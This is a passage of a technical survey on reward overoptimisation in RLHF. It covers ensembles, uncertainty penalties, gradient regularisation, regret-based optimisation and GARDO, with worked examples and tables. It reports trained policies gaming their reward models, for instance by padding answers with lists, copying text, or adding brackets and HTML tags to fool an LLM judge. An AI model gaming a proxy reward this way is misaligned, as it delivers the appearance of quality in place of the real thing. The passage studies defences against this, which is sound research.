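Reward models also need a common zero before their scores can be combined. Suppose one model scores two responses at 0 and 1, and another scores the same two at 5 and 6. Both models imply the same preferences, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the gap between scores. But under the variance rule they appear to disagree strongly about both responses, and the worst-case rule uses only the first model's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum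 of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

With PPO, ensembles gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence, but some policies still overoptimised. All members of an ensemble rewarded several of the same patterns in the outputs. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50 per cent, compared with 8 per cent in the preference data. In summarisation, the average length of the summaries and the longest passage copied from the post both doubled. Training for factual accuracy produced short summaries that left out numbers.

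None of the three rules can prevent this. If all five models score a response worth 0 at 10, the mean and lowest scores are both 10 and the variance is zero. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the data. Far from the data, the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and optimisation can move the policy into that region. Eisenstein and colleagues used a KL penalty throughout their PPO experiments and consider it complementary to better reward models.

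Later research has largely tried to get the benefits of an ensemble without running several full models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes the main approaches. Some methods use one shared network with several output layers, or a mixture of specialised subnetworks. Others average the weights of several reward models into a single model. Averaging makes the reward more robust, but it leaves no disagreement between models to measure.

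### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Low-rank adaptation also makes the ensemble smaller, since each member needs only a small set of added weights. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained five such adapters on one base model. Adapters trained in the ordinary way were too similar, so they added a loss term that pushes the adapters' weight matrices to be linearly independent. They then subtracted a multiple of the five scores' standard deviation from their average.

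Their objection to the KL penalty concerns bad responses that the policy rarely gives. When training samples one, its log-ratio may be small or even negative, so the penalty barely reduces its reward. If the reward model overrates the response, PPO makes it more common. The penalty grows as the response becomes more likely, so it does eventually discourage the response, but only after a delay.

In summarisation, a policy trained on the average reward from the diverse ensemble still overoptimised, but adding the uncertainty penalty stopped this. Both runs used the same reward models, so this is good evidence for the penalty. The evidence that diversity improves the reward model is weaker. A 7-billion-parameter model was 72.0 per cent accurate with diverse adapters, 71.0 per cent with ordinary ones and 68.5 per cent with full fine-tuning, but diversity made no difference to a smaller model's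 accuracy.

Zhai and colleagues kept the KL penalty alongside the uncertainty penalty. They regard the KL penalty as regularisation from the supervised demonstrations, whereas the uncertainty penalty comes from the comparisons. They admit that the uncertainty penalty can be too conservative about good responses close to the data.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, do without an ensemble. A reward model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. If $e$ is the embedding of a response, its uncertainty is

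$$U=b\sqrt{e^{\top}M^{-1}e},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i e_ie_i^{\top}$$

where the sum runs over the responses in the comparisons, $b$ sets the scale and λ is now a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. Suppose embeddings have two directions, and the data contain 100 responses of length 1 along the first and one along the second. With λ = 1, a new response along the first direction has an uncertainty of 0.10*b*, and one along the second has 0.71*b*. This is the same idea as in Zhu and colleagues' linear theory, where the data determine the reward only in the directions they explore.

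The policy then maximises its reward under the worst last-layer weights that are consistent with the data. Zhang and colleagues choose these weights once for the whole policy, which they prove is less pessimistic than discounting each response separately. In the example, let response X have the embedding (1, 1) and response Y have (1, −1). Each has an uncertainty of 0.71*b*. If an error in the second weight makes X's estimated reward too high, it makes Y's too low by the same amount, so a policy that gives each response half the time has an uncertainty of only 0.10*b*.

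This method also keeps the KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues report that the method outperformed standard PPO and earlier uncertainty penalties in human-assisted evaluations. The formula assumes that the embeddings are reliable, so if the network gives an exploit almost the same embedding as a familiar good answer, the exploit's estimated uncertainty will be low.

### A formula that contains the ensemble rules

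The ensemble rules look like separate recipes, and nothing in them determines λ. Hahami and colleagues derive all three from one formula. They start from the adversary described earlier, who replaces the distribution $p$ of a response's possible rewards with a less favourable one, $Q$. The adversary's penalty is β times the KL divergence of $Q$ from $p$, and the effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

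$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

To find the minimum, let $Q^*$ be the distribution obtained by multiplying $p$ by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescaling. Expanding the KL divergence of $Q$ from $Q^*$, as in the proof of the entropy inequality, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

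Only the first term on the right depends on $Q$, and it is zero when $Q=Q^*$. The effective reward is therefore

$$\tilde r=-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

For an ensemble, the average runs over the members' scores. In the earlier example, all five models give response A a score of 2, so its effective reward is 2 at every β. The scores of response B, which are 2.5 from four models and 0 from the fifth, have the same mean, but its effective reward depends on β:

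| β | B, exact formula | B, variance-penalised rule with λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −3.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −8.00 |

As β grows, the formula approaches the mean rule, because the adversary can hardly change the distribution. As β approaches zero, it approaches the worst-case rule. The variance-penalised rule comes from expanding the formula as a series:

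$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\cdots$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores, and κ₃ measures how lopsided they are. Dropping the terms after the variance gives the rule with λ = 1/(2β). The rule is exact if the scores are normally distributed, but B's are not, and at small β it gives B a value far below its lowest score.

Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the shortcut for small ensembles, because a few scores are too few to estimate the later terms. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 per cent. The recommendation looks risky at the values of β common in RLHF. At β = 0.01, it sets λ to 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in their PPO experiment on disagreement. Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning λ may compensate for badly calibrated ensembles. Using separate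 weights for the two roles of β would remove the conflict but leave a setting to tune.

The formula changes the reward and leaves the KL penalty in place. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, and β is 0.5. The optimal policy also gives each half the time under the mean rule, but it gives B only 8 per cent of the time under the effective reward. This is the caution Barla and colleagues found missing from RLHF. But if the ensemble agrees on a wrong score, the formula applies no discount, so it does not solve the problem Eisenstein and colleagues found.

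### Avoiding sharp peaks in the proxy reward

An error that every reward model makes might still be detectable from sudden changes in the proxy reward. If true quality changes gradually between similar responses, a large jump in proxy reward between two of them must be a mistake. This is the reasoning behind the gradient penalty described earlier, from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A policy on a sharp peak is more likely to produce similar responses with very different proxy rewards, so favouring flat peaks should keep the policy where the reward model is more accurate.

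The gradient penalty distinguishes sharp peaks from flat ones because training rarely sits exactly at the top, where the gradient is zero for both. With a single weight, the gradient at a distance of 0.1 from the top is 0.2 if the curvature is 2, and 2 if the curvature is 20. The penalty is proportional to the square of the gradient, so it is a hundred times larger near the sharp peak.

To apply the penalty, the method computes the gradient at the current weights and again after a small step along it, then uses the difference between the two gradients to measure the curvature. In one experiment, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. The extra time was negligible because generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

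Besides the instruction-following experiment reported earlier, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on the maths problems in GSM8K. In one version, a rule checked the answers. In the other, a small language model saw the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. True accuracy on test problems, in per cent, was:

| Training | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B |
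|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 20.7 | 1.9 | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 | 44.2 | 72.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 75.7 |

Without a penalty, policies learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and new HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented the larger model's collapse, but the gradient penalty worked better for both model sizes. With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered accuracy, especially for the smaller model, while the gradient penalty raised it. The results for the smaller model are averages over three runs.

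The gradient penalty's advantage also depended on the reward model. When the researchers repeated the instruction-following pipeline for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gradient penalty clearly beat the KL penalty with the weaker reward models. With the most accurate reward model, resetting the reference policy worked slightly better.

These are strong results for a replacement, but the reward model can still be wrong at a flat peak, and the theory does not fully apply to language models. It assumes a continuous range of responses, a normally distributed policy, and a measure of distance under which similar responses have similar true rewards. Ackermann and colleagues concede that the last assumption is questionable for reasoning tasks, where changing one digit can make a right answer wrong.

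### Guarding against regret

The ensemble rules protect a policy's value by scoring each response according to how low its reward might be. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Yikai Wang, Shang Liu and Jose Blanchet, instead protects against regret, which is the difference between the chosen policy's reward and the reward the best policy would have received under the same true rewards. The method considers every set of rewards whose total difference from the proxy scores for a prompt is at most δ, and chooses the policy that minimises the largest regret across these sets.

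Suppose a prompt has three responses with proxy scores of 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2. Solving both problems gives:

| Aim | First response (%) | Second (%) | Third (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case value | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 75 | 25 | 0 |

A policy that guards against low value splits its probability equally between the top two responses, because favouring either one would give the adversary a better target. A policy that guards against high regret puts more probability on the higher-scoring response, because the adversary could also make that response even better, and the policy's regret would then be high if it rarely chose it. If the scores are correct, the regret-based policy has an expected reward of 2.75 and the value-based policy 2.5. If the higher-scoring response is really worth 1, the regret-based policy gets 1.25 and the value-based policy 1.5.

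Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that the regret-based policy never does worse when the proxy ranks all responses correctly. This condition excludes ordinary reward hacking, in which the proxy ranks an exploit above better responses. The theorem therefore shows that the method makes better use of a good reward model, but it doesn't establish any advantage when the model ranks responses incorrectly.

During training, the method adds a bonus to sampled responses with a high proxy score but a low probability under the policy. The budget δ is a base value plus a term proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. Wang, Liu and Blanchet justify this with the entropy inequality, so they still use KL divergence to measure uncertainty, but they do not penalise it because they see the KL penalty only as a last-resort hedge.

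They compared the method with others on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a separate reward model to supply the true reward. The table gives the highest true reward during training, relative to the initial policy and averaged over five runs:

| Method | Peak true reward | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Regret-based | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| Variance-penalised ensemble | 1.00 | 36 |
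| BSPO | 0.96 | 42 |
| Mean of an ensemble | 0.94 | 33 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 33 |

None of these runs had a KL penalty, so the benchmark does not test whether the method works better than a KL penalty. The researchers also used the stronger reward model to set the initial budget and tune the other settings, which a developer without access to the true reward could not do. A simpler version, which gave the whole bonus to one response in each group, peaked at 1.17, slightly below PPO.

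The poor results for ensembles and BSPO, Dai and colleagues' method of penalising unsupported tokens, are still surprising, because both methods had beaten PPO in their developers' own experiments. The use of peak scores may partly explain the difference, because a run's peak score does not reflect whether the method prevented a later fall.

### Applying the penalty only to suspicious images

GARDO, He and colleagues' method for image generators, keeps the KL penalty but applies it only where the proxy reward looks unreliable. It ranks the images in a batch by the proxy reward and by two other reward models. An image's uncertainty is the share of the batch it beats on the proxy minus the average share it beats on the other two. For example, an image that beats 95 per cent of the batch on the proxy but only 30 and 40 per cent on the others has an uncertainty of 0.60. If it beat 90 and 80 per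 cent on the others, its uncertainty would be 0.10.

GARDO penalises roughly the most uncertain 10 per cent of images. Its uncertainty measure flags overestimates but not underestimates, which fits Buckman and colleagues' result that overestimates cause most of the harm. GARDO also resets the reference policy when the KL divergence passes a threshold or after a fixed number of steps, and it increases the reward signal for good images that differ from the others in their group.

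The main test used GenEval, which scores whether an image contains the right objects, colours and positions. HPSv3, a model of human preferences that played no part in training, measured overall quality. After 2,000 steps the results were:

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
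| GARDO without the diversity component | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO's selective penalty allowed the proxy score to rise as far as it did without a penalty, and prevented much of the loss in quality. Unlike the ordinary penalty, however, it did not improve on the original model's quality. GARDO came closer to combining a high proxy score with high quality in the earlier task of rendering legible text. After 600 steps, its legibility score was 0.92, as high as without a penalty, and its preference score was 9.75, slightly below that of the ordinary penalty.

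GARDO also did better in the earlier counting test. Its model drew ten objects correctly 38 per cent of the time, about 10 percentage points more than models trained with no penalty or with β = 0.01. The diversity component may explain part of this gain, because it encourages the model to explore.

The experiments don't fully separate the effect of targeting from the effect of a weaker penalty. GARDO applied a penalty weight of β = 0.04 to about a tenth of the images, which averages about 0.004 over the batch, less than half the weight in the ordinary run. Penalising a random tenth of the images at the same weight, with the same resets, would show how much the uncertainty estimate contributes.
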